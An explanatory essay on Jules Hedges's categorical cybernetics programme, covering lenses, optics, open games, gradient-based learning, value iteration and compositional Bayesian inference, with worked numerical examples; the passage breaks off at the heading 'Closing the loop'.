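# Jules Hedges's "Categorical Cybernetics: A Manifesto" and the research programme that followed

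## What Hedges proposed in 2019 and why

Categorical cybernetics is a research programme in applied mathematics. Its researchers use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things connect and combine, to study systems that something or someone steers, such as a machine under a controller, a neural network in training, or a game whose players each pursue their own payoff. The mathematician and computer scientist Jules Hedges proposed the programme in a 2019 blog post, "Categorical Cybernetics: A Manifesto".

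Hedges works in applied category theory, which uses the methods of category theory in subjects outside pure mathematics. The Foresight Institute's *Compositional game theory*, an event page for one of his talks, lists his main interests as microeconomics and machine learning and his post as a lectureship at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. His colleague Matteo Capucci (2023), in *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*, recalls that Hedges coined the term "categorical cybernetics" after several years on compositional game theory, an attempt to build large games by joining small ones. That work was still going on in the year of the manifesto. In October 2019 Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2019), in *Bayesian open games*, extended a 2018 version of the theory that they judged too limited for many economic applications because it could not represent chance.

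In May 2022, Hedges wrote *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* for the CyberCat Institute, a non-profit he had co-founded, and called the post partly an update of the manifesto. The following account of the 2019 text is based on that post. The field, its name and a definition of cybernetics date from 2019, while Hedges's supporting arguments come from the 2022 post.

### A word with a bad reputation

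Hedges defines cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems. Control theory studies how to choose a system's inputs so that it behaves as one wants, as a thermostat does with a heater. Systems theory studies how parts make up a whole. Hedges places cybernetics where these two fields interact.

Hedges had reason to define "cybernetics", because writers over the decades have used it to mean more or less what they liked. The word comes from the Greek for "steersman", and the mathematician Norbert Wiener popularised it with a 1948 book on control and communication in animals and machines. In Beardsley's thread *Semiotics and Cybernetics* (2020), on a message board for category theorists, Hedges described the old field as a study of complex systems, optimisation and especially control, between computer science and economics and sometimes including biology. Another participant answered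 the same question with a joke that the cyberneticist Stafford Beer used to tell, about a doctoral student who asks to be executed before his professor, whose last request is to give the definitive answer to what cybernetics is.

Accounts of what happened to the original movement differ slightly. According to Hedges, cybernetics went through a hype cycle in the 1960s and 1970s, its supporters claimed too much, and the field fell apart, leaving its name an academic dirty word. *Yes, okay, sure, but what is Cybernetics? (2022)*, a personal blog post from a few months earlier, supports at least his account of the bad reputation, describing the old theories of feedback and control as "at best ignored, and at worst reviled".

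*Cybernetic Environment (2023)*, a design-focused history of the movement, gives a less scandalous explanation. The first wave of cyberneticists studied self-regulating systems and built machines as physical experiments on them. Their ideas had direct uses in control systems. Many of the practical people then left for narrower disciplines such as computer science, robotics and artificial intelligence, and cybernetics never became an independent discipline.

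Both accounts can be true, but a field that died of exaggeration needs restraint, while one that died because its members specialised needs a reason for the specialists to talk to each other again. Hedges's mathematics could plausibly help with the second problem. He wants to keep the old movement's habit of crossing between disciplines, and he uses "cybernetics" to mean both the theory and its practice in engineering, economics, ecology, political science and anywhere else it might be useful. He thinks the subject matter is more important now than it was fifty years ago, and he also admits that the word is "just too cool to not use".

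### Models made from parts

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for joining arrows end to end. Devcon's *Compositionality*, a set of conference slides, describes the objects as systems and the arrows as processes. Every object has an identity arrow, the process that does nothing. The joining rule must be associative, which means that joining three processes in a row gives the same result whichever adjacent pair is joined first. In the most familiar category, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions. Joining a function from orders to parcels with a function from parcels to postage gives a function from orders to postage.

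Hedges mainly wants compositionality from this, meaning that one can understand a whole from its parts and how they join. Modelling systems as arrows in a category provides it by default, because a category includes a rule for joining arrows. Hedges observes that machine learning is also compositional, since engineers build networks out of layers, but only informally.

He expects two further gains. The first is that models of this kind look a good deal like programs, which also consist of functions feeding into one another, so a modeller is already "half way to computer implementation". That estimate seems about right, since Hedges (2020) reported in *Open games*, a set of slides from April 2020, that his category of games was easy to implement in the programming language Haskell but that working with real examples was still very impractical. He went on to design a special-purpose language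 for the job. The second gain is a disciplined way to talk about how models from different fields interact. If an engineer's model of a power station and an economist's model of an electricity market are arrows in the same category, the category determines whether they fit together and what they form when they do. Category theory covers only how the models connect, so modellers still have to get each one right.

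Hedges had already argued for compositionality in a 2018 blog post, "On compositionality". He wrote that one should design a system by combining smaller subsystems and reason about it by following the same structure. He called this "strictly necessary for working at scale", in a passage quoted in the newsletter essay *Compositional components, emergent protocols*. Without it, a technique that solves one problem may be useless on a problem ten times the size.

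In the same post, Hedges says that the opposite of compositionality is emergent effects, which make a system more than the sum of its parts. Nobody can understand such a system from its parts alone, so the usual scientific method of dividing a thing up and explaining the pieces fails.

This is in tension with a field that has "complex systems" in its definition. Hedges's own examples of emergent systems were biology and the game theory of economists, according to *On compositionality* (2018), a notice of the post on the programming-language weblog Lambda the Ultimate. Cyberneticists used to work in both areas. The newsletter essay argues that emergence is what matters in a living system, and that feedback alone is enough to produce it, because once a system's next state depends on its own history, the whole is no longer the sum of the parts. If that is right, a science of feedback is one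 of the least likely places to find compositional models.

Hedges listed game theory among the emergent systems, but he had already spent years making it compositional, so he cannot have meant that the label is permanent. A description of a single player in isolation is incomplete, because what the player should do depends on payoffs that other players help to determine. If the description also includes a channel through which payoffs arrive from outside, the parts can fit together. Hedges considers compositionality "extremely delicate" and worth going to extreme lengths for, and adding this channel is an example of the lengths he went to.

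The technique may not carry over to biology, because a cell, unlike a game, doesn't come with payoffs already specified. Toby Smithe, another early contributor to categorical cybernetics, made a more modest defence of the compositional approach in Perrone's thread *July 7* (2020). He argued that emergent effects may remain, but that the approach at least makes researchers aware of them, so that they can try to analyse them precisely. The contributor at Lambda the Ultimate doubted that the distinction was so sharp, since programmers know many interfaces that work most of the time but expose their internal details when they fail.

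### Why learning and strategy count as control

In the 2022 post, Hedges gives two reasons for including neural networks and games in the definition. The first is that both subjects belonged to the old cybernetics. The second, which he says lies at the heart of the programme, is that the category theory of control overlaps hugely with the category theory of learning and of strategic analysis. He adds that one can see learning and strategic analysis as aspects of control "with a certain amount of squinting".

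*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021), which Hedges co-wrote, makes the comparison more exact. It considers processes that interact with both an environment and a controller. The controller sends settings forward into the process and receives feedback from it. In a layer of a neural network, the settings are the weights, the numbers that determine how the layer turns inputs into outputs. The controller is an optimiser such as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the feedback is information about that error. In a game, the controllers are the players, their settings are strategies, and the feedback is their payoffs. On this account, a cybernetic system is a dynamical system that one or more agents steer.

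Games fit the pattern less well than networks do. Gradient descent works in steps, using the feedback it has just received. Players in classical game theory optimise perfectly by considering what would have happened had they moved differently, so they need more than a single payoff. Capucci and colleagues need additional mathematics to describe such players. They also remark that agency belongs to the model of a system, not to the system itself. Calling a player or an optimiser a controller is therefore a decision about where to draw a boundary, and it has to be justified by what it lets the modeller do.

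The definition has since loosened. Capucci's *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics* (2022) describes cybernetic systems as those with control mechanisms and interactive feedback. This description clearly covers control, games and learning, and no longer requires the system to be complex.

### Lenses

The mathematical object underlying all this is the lens, a two-way process made of two functions. The forward function takes an input to an output. The backward function takes the input and a response to the output, and produces a response for the previous stage. The name comes from database research, where the forward function extracts part of a record and the backward function writes an edited version of that part back into the whole. Hedges uses the word more broadly, for anything that has this two-way structure and composes in the same way.

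In symbols, a lens goes from one pair of sets, (X+, X−), to another, (Y+, Y−). The sets marked with a plus hold what travels forward, and those marked with a minus hold what travels back. The lens itself is a pair of functions:

v : X+ → Y+

u : X+ × Y− → X−

Now put a second lens, with functions v2 and u2, after a first one with functions v1 and u1. Going forward there is nothing to it, as the second function simply acts on the result of the first:

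v(x) = v2(v1(x))

Going backward takes more care:

u(x, z) = u1(x, u2(v1(x), z))

The response z comes from beyond the second stage. The second stage's backward function takes z and the stage's original input, v1(x), which was the output of the first stage, and computes a response for the first stage. The first stage's backward function combines that response with the original x and passes the result back to whatever came before.

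Suppose a mill turns 100 kilograms of grain into 80 kilograms of flour, and a bakery turns the flour into 160 loaves, two per kilogram. Money moves in the opposite direction. The bakery keeps £1 for each kilogram of flour it used and passes the rest to the mill, which keeps 10 pence for each kilogram of grain and passes the rest to the farmer. If the loaves sell for £300, the bakery keeps £80 and passes back £220, and the mill keeps £10 and passes back £210. Together, the two businesses form a single lens that turns 100 kilograms of grain into 160 loaves and returns £210 to the farmer from £300 of sales. The bakery needs to know how much flour it received to work out its share, so the backward rule includes v1(x), which here is the 80 kilograms of flour.

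Hedges notes in the 2020 slides that it is not obvious that this way of joining lenses is associative. It is, though, and one can check it by writing out three stages in a row. However one groups them, a final response w comes back as

u1(x, u2(v1(x), u3(v2(v1(x)), w)))

The identity lens passes its input forward and the response back, both unchanged. Lenses are therefore the arrows of a category, and everything above about building models from parts applies to them. The chain rule of calculus, which gives the derivative of one function applied to the result of another, has the same form. So does backpropagation, which trains neural networks by sending error information from the output back towards the input.

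### The narrower programme of 2022

In the same 2022 post, Hedges limited the CyberCat Institute's work to a small set of closely related tools, rather than every application of category theory to cybernetics. These were roughly the tools with a family resemblance to open games, which are pieces of games with inputs and outputs that Hedges had been joining together since before the manifesto. The tools all model processes that run forward in time while some information appears to flow backward. Such processes are described using the optic, a generalised lens.

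Optics generalise lenses to handle processes that can give different outputs from the same input. The backward rule for lenses uses the input x twice and has to run the first stage's forward function again. This does no harm with an ordinary function, but if the mill's yield varied from day to day, a second run on the same 100 kilograms might give 76 kilograms of flour instead of 80. The bakery would then settle its accounts for 76 kilograms when it had received 80. An optic avoids the second run. Its forward part produces the output together with some stored information, called the residual, and its backward part uses the residual and the response without going back to the input. In the mill's case, the residual would include the number 80. Where data can be copied and discarded freely, as with ordinary functions between sets, optics are the same thing as lenses.

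By 2022 Hedges could list several processes besides backpropagation that he and others had described with optics. One was value iteration, which works out how good each state of a decision problem is by reasoning back from later rewards. Others were Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, and filtering, which estimates a system's hidden state from noisy measurements. The last, which he had no name for, was the process at the centre of compositional game theory.

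The list is varied, but everything on it fits the tool, and Hedges did not mention tools in his 2019 definition. The emphasis had moved further a year later, when the Bayes Centre announced a talk by Hedges, *Introduction to categorical cybernetics* (2023). The announcement defines the term as a general theory of categories of optics and related constructions, plus many specific examples, which tend to come from topics once called cybernetics. Hedges's 2019 definition includes problems about controlling complex systems that do not have the shape of an optic or something close to one, but these problems have no obvious place in the field as he described it in 2023.

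## The case that learning and games share one structure

The best evidence for the programme is *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, the 2021 paper in which Capucci and colleagues use the same kind of arrow, called a parametrised optic, to describe a neural network in training and a game between rational players. Their central claim, stated in their slides for the paper, is that parametrised optics are "the right setting" for cybernetic processes. No proof could establish this, but the paper shows in detail which signals in a network correspond to which signals in a game, and where the correspondence fails.

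### The precursors

Games and learning already had separate compositional theories. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2018) defines an open game by four items: a set of strategies, a play function that turns a strategy and an observation into a move, a coplay function that computes the value passed back to earlier stages, and a best-response relation that specifies which strategies are good replies to which. The paper calls the value passed back "coutility". In its example, someone gives a friend money to buy a bottle of champagne from a shop that the model leaves out. The bottle that comes back is coutility for the friend's part of the game and utility for the giver's.

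The best-response relation depends on a context, which consists of a starting state and a function from moves to payoffs. An open game has to define best responses for every possible context, because nobody knows in advance what it will be joined to. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) treats this use of all payoff functions, instead of a single one, as the main distinguishing feature of compositional models of games.

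Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, did something similar for supervised learning, in which an algorithm trains on inputs paired with correct outputs. If one algorithm learns to turn A into B and a second learns to turn B into C, joining them is a problem because the training examples pair an A with a C, which leaves the first without a target. They therefore added a request function, which the second algorithm uses to pass back the B that would have given a better output. They then proved that gradient descent is compositional, meaning that setting up learning for each part of a network and then joining the parts gives the same result as joining the parts and then setting up learning for the whole.

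The two definitions match almost item for item. *From open learners to open games* (Hedges, 2019) proves that every learning algorithm of this kind can be converted into an open game. The conversion respects how algorithms are joined and never turns two different algorithms into the same game. Parameters become strategies and requests become coplay, roughly as if a separate player controlled each parameter. Some games do not come from any learning algorithm, however, because a learning algorithm needs only the correct answer for the present input, while a game's context must include the payoff that every possible move would have produced. Hedges suggested that these counterfactual payoffs are the only significant difference between elementary machine learning and elementary game theory.

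A structure common to both theories requires more than fitting one inside the other. *Dioptics* (Dalrymple, 2019) proposed one a few months later, with components that have three "legs" (inputs, outputs and parameters), each carrying signals in both directions. The paper was work in progress, and its main statements were conjectures. Dalrymple identified reparametrisation as the main bottleneck. This operation, which changes the controls through which someone sets a component's parameters, is central to the 2021 paper.

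### From lens to parametrised optic

A lens goes back to its original input on the backward pass, while an optic uses a stored residual. In the notation used earlier for lenses, an optic from (X+, X−) to (Y+, Y−) consists of a set M of possible residuals and two functions:

v : X+ → M × Y+

u : M × Y− → X−

Riley's *Categories of Optics* (2018) describes the residual as "scratch space". Nothing outside the optic can inspect it, so two descriptions count as the same optic if they differ only in whether some processing of the stored information happens before or after storage. The mill in the earlier example could store the weight of the grain, 100 kilograms, and work out its £10 fee on the way back, or work out the fee immediately and store that. Both descriptions give the same optic. A lens is the special case that stores the whole input.

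An optic doesn't distinguish between data that flow through a process and settings that someone chooses. The Para construction adds that distinction. In Para, an arrow from X to Y is a set P of parameters together with a function

f : P × X → Y

Joining it to a second arrow, g : Q × Y → Z, keeps both parameters:

(q, p, x) ↦ g(q, f(p, x))

A network of fifty layers has one combined parameter, made up of the weights of all fifty, and the construction keeps track of which weights belong to which layer. Reparametrisation puts a function r : P′ → P in front of the parameter, so the controller sets p′ and the process uses r(p′). If r copies one number into two places, two parts of the system share a setting.

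Applying Para to optics gives the parametrised optic, which has a pair of wires on each of its three sides:

v : P+ × X+ → M × Y+

u : M × Y− → P− × X−

The controls now carry signals both ways, so a reparametrisation is itself an optic. Capucci and colleagues interpret the wires roughly as follows.

| Wire | Layer of a neural network | Player in a game |
|---|---|---|
| X+ (input) | Data from the previous layer | What the player observes |
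| P+ (parameter) | Weights | Strategy |
| Y+ (output) | Data for the next layer | Move |
| Y− (response to the output) | Gradient with respect to the output | Payoffs that follow from the move |
| P− (feedback to the controller) | Gradient with respect to the weights | The player's own reward |
| X− (response for the previous stage) | Gradient with respect to the input | Payoffs handed back to earlier stages |
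| M (residual) | Values stored for the backward pass | Memory that ties the feedback to the move made |

Completing a network requires training data at the input end, a loss function at the output end and an optimiser on the parameter wires. A game needs a starting state, a payoff function and a way of choosing strategies in the same three places.

### One step of learning

The smallest useful layer multiplies its input x by a single weight p, so f(p, x) = p·x. Let p = 3 and x = 2, let the correct answer be 10, and let the loss be half the squared error.

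On the forward pass, 3 enters on the parameter wire and 2 on the input wire. The layer stores both as its residual and puts 6 on the output wire. The loss is half of 4², or 8. Its derivative with respect to the prediction is the prediction minus the correct answer, so 6 − 10 = −4 comes back on the response wire. The minus sign means that a higher prediction would reduce the loss. The layer's backward function multiplies this number, d, by each of the stored values:

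u((p, x), d) = (d·x, d·p)

It sends −4 × 2 = −8 to the controller and −4 × 3 = −12 to the previous stage.

The weight is still 3 at this point. The learning happens in a separate optic on the parameter wires, which passes the weight forward unchanged and, on the way back, combines it with its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

3 − 0.1 × (−8) = 3.8

The next prediction is 3.8 × 2 = 7.6, and the loss falls from 8 to 2.88.

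The −12 is needed when there is an earlier layer. Suppose the input of 2 came from an earlier layer of the same kind, with a weight of 1 and an input of 2. The earlier layer receives −12 as the gradient on its output and sends −12 × 2 = −24 to its own controller. Differentiating the two layers as a single function gives the same number, because the rule for joining lenses applies the chain rule. In *Backprop as Functor*, the later layer would instead request an input of 2 − (−12) = 14. The paper's theorem puts a condition on the error function so that gradients can be converted into such requests. Passing the gradient itself avoids the conversion.

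*Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) works out the learning half in more detail. It makes the loss a parametrised lens too, with the correct answer as its parameter. It also puts the step size at the loss end, so the signals arrive already scaled and the optimiser adds 0.8 to the weight, which again gives 3.8. Optimisers that use a history of past updates, such as Adam, fit the framework once the parameter wires carry that history along with the weights. The framework also covers circuits of true-or-false values, where no quantity changes smoothly, because it needs an operation that obeys the rules of a derivative but doesn't need real numbers.

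The 2021 paper's most ambitious learning example is the generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes artificial images and a discriminator assigns each image a cost that should be low for realistic images. Capucci and colleagues put gradient descent on the generator's parameter wires and gradient ascent on the discriminator's, so the two networks use the same training signal for opposite purposes. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for artificial images and once for real ones. A reparametrisation makes the two copies a single agent by sending the same weights to both and adding the gradients that come back. Hedges had asked in 2019 whether the intuition that these networks play a game against each other could be made precise. This construction goes a good way towards answering that question, and the same copying and adding is useful for ordinary games too.

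### Goals as selection relations

To describe players who compare every option, Capucci and colleagues use selection relations. For an agent who chooses from a set X and cares about outcomes in a set R, a selection relation is a set of pairs:

ε ⊆ X × (X → R)

The pair (x, k) belongs to the relation if the agent accepts the choice x when the function k determines the outcome of each choice. For an agent who maximises a numerical payoff, the relation is called argmax, and it contains (x, k) when k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every alternative x′. An agent who accepts any payoff of at least 2 has a different relation and may accept several choices. The outcomes don't have to be numbers.

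A choice x is equivalent to a lens from a trivial pair, whose wires carry nothing, to (X, R), and the function k is likewise equivalent to a lens from (X, R) to that trivial pair. One can therefore attach a selection relation, which expresses an agent's goal, to the parameter wires of any parametrised optic. The rest of the system, once closed off, supplies k.

Two agents who choose without communicating need a joint relation, which the paper calls the Nash product:

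ε ⊠ δ = { ((x, y), k) : (x, k_y) ∈ ε and (y, k_x) ∈ δ }

Here k_y gives the first agent's outcome for each of its choices while y stays fixed, and k_x does the same for the second agent while x stays fixed. If both agents are maximisers, the pairs that satisfy this condition are the Nash equilibria, in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Capucci and colleagues also proved that reparametrising each agent separately gives the same result whether it is done before or after taking the product.

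### The Prisoner's Dilemma with two agents and with one

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). With the payoffs that Ghani, Hedges and colleagues use, and the first player's payoff listed first, the game is:

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| First player: D | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

In the new framework, the game is two decisions side by side, joined to this payoff function. Each decision has its own argmax. A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. This is true for both players, so the Nash product of the two argmaxes accepts only (D, D).

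Changing only what sits on the parameter wires, with the decisions and payoffs left as they are, gives a model with a single agent. An optic on those wires passes both choices forward unchanged and adds the two payoffs on the way back, with a single argmax above it. The agent compares totals of 4 for (C, C), 3 for each mixed outcome and 2 for (D, D), and chooses (C, C).

Capucci and colleagues give this second result for the Prisoner's Dilemma without specifying payoffs, but it holds only if the players' total payoff is higher when both cooperate than when just one does, as 4 exceeds 3 here. If defecting against a cooperator gave a payoff of 5 instead of 3, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the total would be 5 when just one player defects, and the single agent would choose one of those outcomes. The example shows that a modeller can change who decides without rebuilding the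 game. It doesn't show how to get two selfish players to cooperate, since the modified game has only one player.

### Separating agents from decisions

Earlier open games had no way to make that change. Each decision had its own maximiser built in, which treated agents and decisions as the same thing. This gives wrong answers when one player makes two decisions. For example, a player might set two switches and receive 1 if both point left, 2 if both point right and nothing otherwise. If each decision is checked separately, pointing both switches left counts as optimal, because moving either one alone reduces the payoff to nothing. But the player would do better by moving both. A reparametrisation fixes this by grouping the two decisions under one agent, whose argmax compares all four settings. In *Games with players*, a talk from the same spring, Capucci (2021) counts the correct treatment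 of such cases among the main gains of the new version.

A companion paper, *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021), proves that this works for standard games. It translates the tree diagrams that textbooks use for games with several moves into open games, and shows that the open games have the same Nash equilibria as the trees. Hidden information requires the copying trick again. A player who cannot tell two positions apart chooses one move, and an optic copies it to both. The result for these games was new. The paper leaves infinite trees, and stricter notions of equilibrium than Nash's, for later work.

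The companion paper also acknowledges limits to compositionality. It calls a game without its agents' goals an "arena". Arenas combine freely, and games can also be joined in sequence or side by side as long as their players stay separate. But when a modeller regroups decisions or gives the players a choice between games, no general rule determines the new goals. In the two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the goals of two separate maximisers do not determine the goal of one agent who makes both choices. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues therefore advise building the whole arena first and assigning goals last. This is a significant concession for a programme meant to explain wholes through their parts, because goals make a game strategic.

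### Agency as a modelling choice

In Capucci's talk, an agent has a way to act, a way to observe the results and a way to evaluate them. In a game, these are a strategy, a reward and a selection relation. The list is short enough to fit a firm or a piece of software as easily as a person, and it includes no test for whether something is an agent.

The 2021 paper's remark that agency belongs to the model, not to the system, has a mathematical basis. Every arrow in Para is an arrow of the original category with some of its inputs designated as parameters. The function p·x does not determine which input is the weight and which is the data. Cruttwell and colleagues use this freedom to describe "deep dreaming", a technique that holds a network's weights fixed and adjusts the input. In the worked example, the optimiser would receive −12 instead of −8, the input would rise from 2 to 3.2, and the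 next prediction would be 9.6.

### Where the common structure ends

Every model in the new framework determines an open game, but not every open game comes from such a model. The 2018 definition of open games puts no restrictions on the best-response relation, which could even depend on payoffs for moves that no available strategy produces. A selection relation can depend only on the rewards that the available strategies lead to. Capucci and colleagues consider the narrower version an improvement, since each of its parts has a clear meaning in game theory, and it would be odd to want games whose best responses depend on payoffs for unavailable moves.

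Some of the mathematics was also unfinished. To place parametrised processes side by side, the paper assumes that the order of the parameters makes no difference, which its authors admit is rarely true in practice. They say only that they believe the general case works. The part of their Prisoner's Dilemma diagrams that shows the agents is informal.

A larger difference between learning and games is what the agents do with their feedback. In the worked example, gradient descent would adjust the weight until it settled at 5, where the prediction is 10 and the gradient is zero. Capucci's talk treats such a resting point as the learner's version of an equilibrium. But the gradient is also zero at a local minimum of the loss that is not the lowest one, so a learner can settle at a setting that argmax would not select. The optics describe how signals reach the agents in both cases, but describing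 what the agents do with those signals still takes one theory for learning and another for games.

Capucci and colleagues acknowledge that their core construction also lacks a feedback mechanism, which they call central to cybernetics. A parametrised optic sends information back to the controller, but it describes a single pass and doesn't put the new weight of 3.8 back on the parameter wire for the next one. In learning, the loop comes from running the optimiser again, while games don't need a loop because the analysis goes straight to equilibrium. Starting with Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, researchers have tried to bring the players' reasoning about alternatives into the dynamics of the game.

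## Whether the framework reaches control, inference and feedback over time

The 2021 framework took its worked examples from learning and games. Since then, Hedges and others have tried to extend it to control problems, Bayesian inference and processes that repeat. Optics describe very well how rewards, evidence or errors travel back through a chain of stages. But they mostly don't describe how an agent picks its best option or whether a repeated process settles down, and control engineers care about both.

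### Control as a chain of optics

The Markov decision process is the standard model of a control problem in which time passes in steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a possibly random rule for the next state, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy picks an action for every state. The problem is to find the policy with the largest total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor β between 0 and 1.

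Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the discount factor is 0.9. In A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move to B for a reward of 1. B pays 2 at every step, and the agent never leaves it. Value iteration solves such problems by keeping an estimate V of what each state is worth and repeatedly updating it:

V′(x) = the maximum, over actions a, of U(x, a) + β·V(f(x, a))

Here U gives the reward and f gives the next state. In *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (2022), Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto separate the choice of action from the evaluation of it. Once a policy π has fixed the actions, the evaluation is an optic. Its forward pass takes a state x, stores x and the action π(x) as the residual, and outputs the next state. Its backward pass receives a number r, the estimated worth of everything from the next state onwards, and returns

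U(x, π(x)) + β·r

The estimate V closes the chain at the far end, because it takes in a state and returns a number. Joining the policy's optic to V gives the improved estimate. Starting from zero, and with a policy of moving from A to B, each round is one backward pass from each state:

| Round | Starting state | State sent forward | Number returned by V | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
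| 1 | B | B | 0 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 |
| 2 | A | B | 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |
| 2 | B | B | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 |
| 3 | A | B | 3.8 | 1 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 4.42 |
| 3 | B | B | 3.8 | 2 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 5.42 |

Each round adds one more optic to the front of the chain. The estimates approach 19 for A and 20 for B. After n rounds both are too low by 20 × 0.9ⁿ, so it takes 73 rounds to get within 0.01.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto show that improving a value estimate and joining optics are the same operation. They take the proof that the values converge from existing textbooks. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for example, gives the standard guarantee that value iteration reaches the optimal values from any starting estimate. The usual proof relies on each update shrinking the distance between any two estimates. To derive the guarantee from the optics themselves, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto would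 need a suitable notion of distance between optics, and they did not know whether one exists. Control theorists already had both the algorithm and its guarantee.

Work by other researchers gives an idea of what a new guarantee would look like. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) deals with the probability of reaching a target. It starts from a practical weakness of value iteration, which approaches the answer from below but gives no bound on the remaining error. An existing remedy is to guess an upper bound and apply the update to it. If no value rises, the guess is an upper bound. The same test works in the example above. A guess of 19.5 for A and 20.5 for B becomes 19.45 and 20.45. Both values fall, so the true values cannot be higher than the guess.

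Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto's examples also show where optics are hard to apply. For a pendulum balanced on a cart, whose equations of motion describe continuous change, they had to divide time into steps and approximate the motion near the upright position. Another example is a saver with a randomly varying income. The category they used for normally distributed quantities allows only straight-line functions with added noise. It cannot express the rule that a bank balance never falls below zero, so they let the balance go negative.

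They call continuous time a "serious challenge" for any approach in which joining arrows means doing one thing after another. Open games have the same difficulty with pursuit games, in which one player chases another without taking turns. Much of classical control theory uses differential equations, so this is a large gap for a programme that defines its subject as control.

### Learning from samples

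In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know the rules of its environment and has to learn from what happens. The 2022 paper included Q-learning, a well-known algorithm of this kind, but acknowledged that its description of the algorithm no longer made essential use of optics. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) returned to the problem with parametrised optics.

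Their simplest case is SARSA, named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. The agent keeps a table with an estimate for each pair of a state and an action. Suppose the table has 0 for moving out of A and 2 for the action the agent will take next in B. The agent moves, collects a reward of 1 and arrives in B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the first entry is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and a learning rate of 0.5 raises the entry from 0 to 1.4.

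In the new framework, the observed sequence is the parameter of an optic that computes the target. That computation is part of the backward pass of a larger optic, the agent's model, whose forward pass turns the table into a policy. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto vary these pieces to describe methods that learn from complete runs, methods that learn from single steps, and methods that replace the table with a neural network. Learning from recorded data is the case in which the agent's actions do not affect the environment. They consider this range of cases strong evidence that the approach is natural. It is good evidence that the framework covers many methods, but all of the algorithms were already known, and the details of convergence are left for future work.

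They also found that improving a policy does not arise from an optic in the way that improving a value estimate does, a point their earlier paper had left unclear. In round 2 of the example, choosing the best action in A means comparing 0.9 for staying with 2.8 for moving, which requires evaluating V at both next states. An optic sends one state forward and gets one number back, so the maximum has to come from outside the optic, as argmax did for the players of a game.

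### Inference, passive and active

Bayesian inference fits the framework better. Suppose a machine reads a hidden die, works out whether the number is even or odd, and sends the answer to a faulty display that shows the wrong word 10% of the time. An observer who sees "even" can update a belief about the die by working backwards in two stages. First, if the die is fair, even and odd were equally likely beforehand, so the number is now 90% likely to be even. Then, splitting that 90% equally among 2, 4 and 6, and the other 10% equally among 1, 3 and 5, gives 30% for each even number and about 3.3% for each odd one. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole machine at once gives the same answer.

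The working depends on information from the forward pass. If the die is loaded so that it shows an even number 70% of the time, the same message makes "even" about 95% likely. The display's backward rule therefore needs to know what the first stage was likely to send it, much as the bakery needed to know how much flour it had received. In symbols, if c is the first stage, d the second and π the prior belief about the die, then

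(d after c)†π = c†π after d†(c∗π)

The dagger stands for the backward, belief-updating version of a process, and c∗π is the prior after it has passed through the first stage.

Hedges conjectured this rule in 2019, and Toby Smithe proved it in *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (2020). It holds for chains of any length. The one qualification is that Bayes' rule gives no answer for observations of probability zero. *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference* (Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe, 2023) handles these with a version of lenses that can exclude impossible observations. Smithe's thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), bases a theory of inference in layered systems on the rule.

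Hedges says that a few people already knew the rule, though he and Smithe could not find it written down in one place. Braithwaite and colleagues wrote that something like it underlies probabilistic programming languages, which let a programmer describe a random process and then infer its hidden causes. A year later, Hedges reported that he had been wrong to think so, and that these languages treat a model as a single block. If he is right, the rule suggests a different way to build such software. Smithe and Perin (2025) present such a design in *AutoBayes*. They keep intermediate results, such as whether the die roll was even, as part of the model instead of averaging over them, which avoids a computationally intensive step. They also show how to assemble the loss function for approximate inference from losses for the model's parts. They believe that the rule "heralds a new era for Bayesian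 methods", but they left the implementation for later.

Hedges described a limit of the framework in a 2024 post for the CyberCat Institute, *Passive Inference is Compositional, Active Inference is Emergent*. In passive inference, the forward processes are fixed and the system learns only to run them backwards, usually by adjusting an approximation. Training the stages one at a time, from last to first, gives the right answer, and Hedges and Smithe conjecture that training them all at once does too.

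In active inference, the system learns the forward processes as well. In the example, the display's backward rule depends on how often the first stage sends "even". If the system is still learning how the first stage behaves, that frequency keeps changing, while the first stage learns from the answers the display's rule sends back. Hedges and Smithe also conjecture that the parts can then fail to reach true beliefs even if the outside world stays the same. Hedges hopes that the resulting behaviour, which is emergent in his sense, may have something to do with intelligence, but he admits that nothing is known about it.

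The negative conjecture matters more than its tentative wording suggests. Active inference also commonly means treating predictions as commands, so that predicting "my arm will rise" makes the arm rise. A system that predicts, learns and acts in this way is about as close as anything in the programme to what the early cyberneticists wanted to understand, and the programme's inventors expect compositionality to fail for it.

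### Closing the loop

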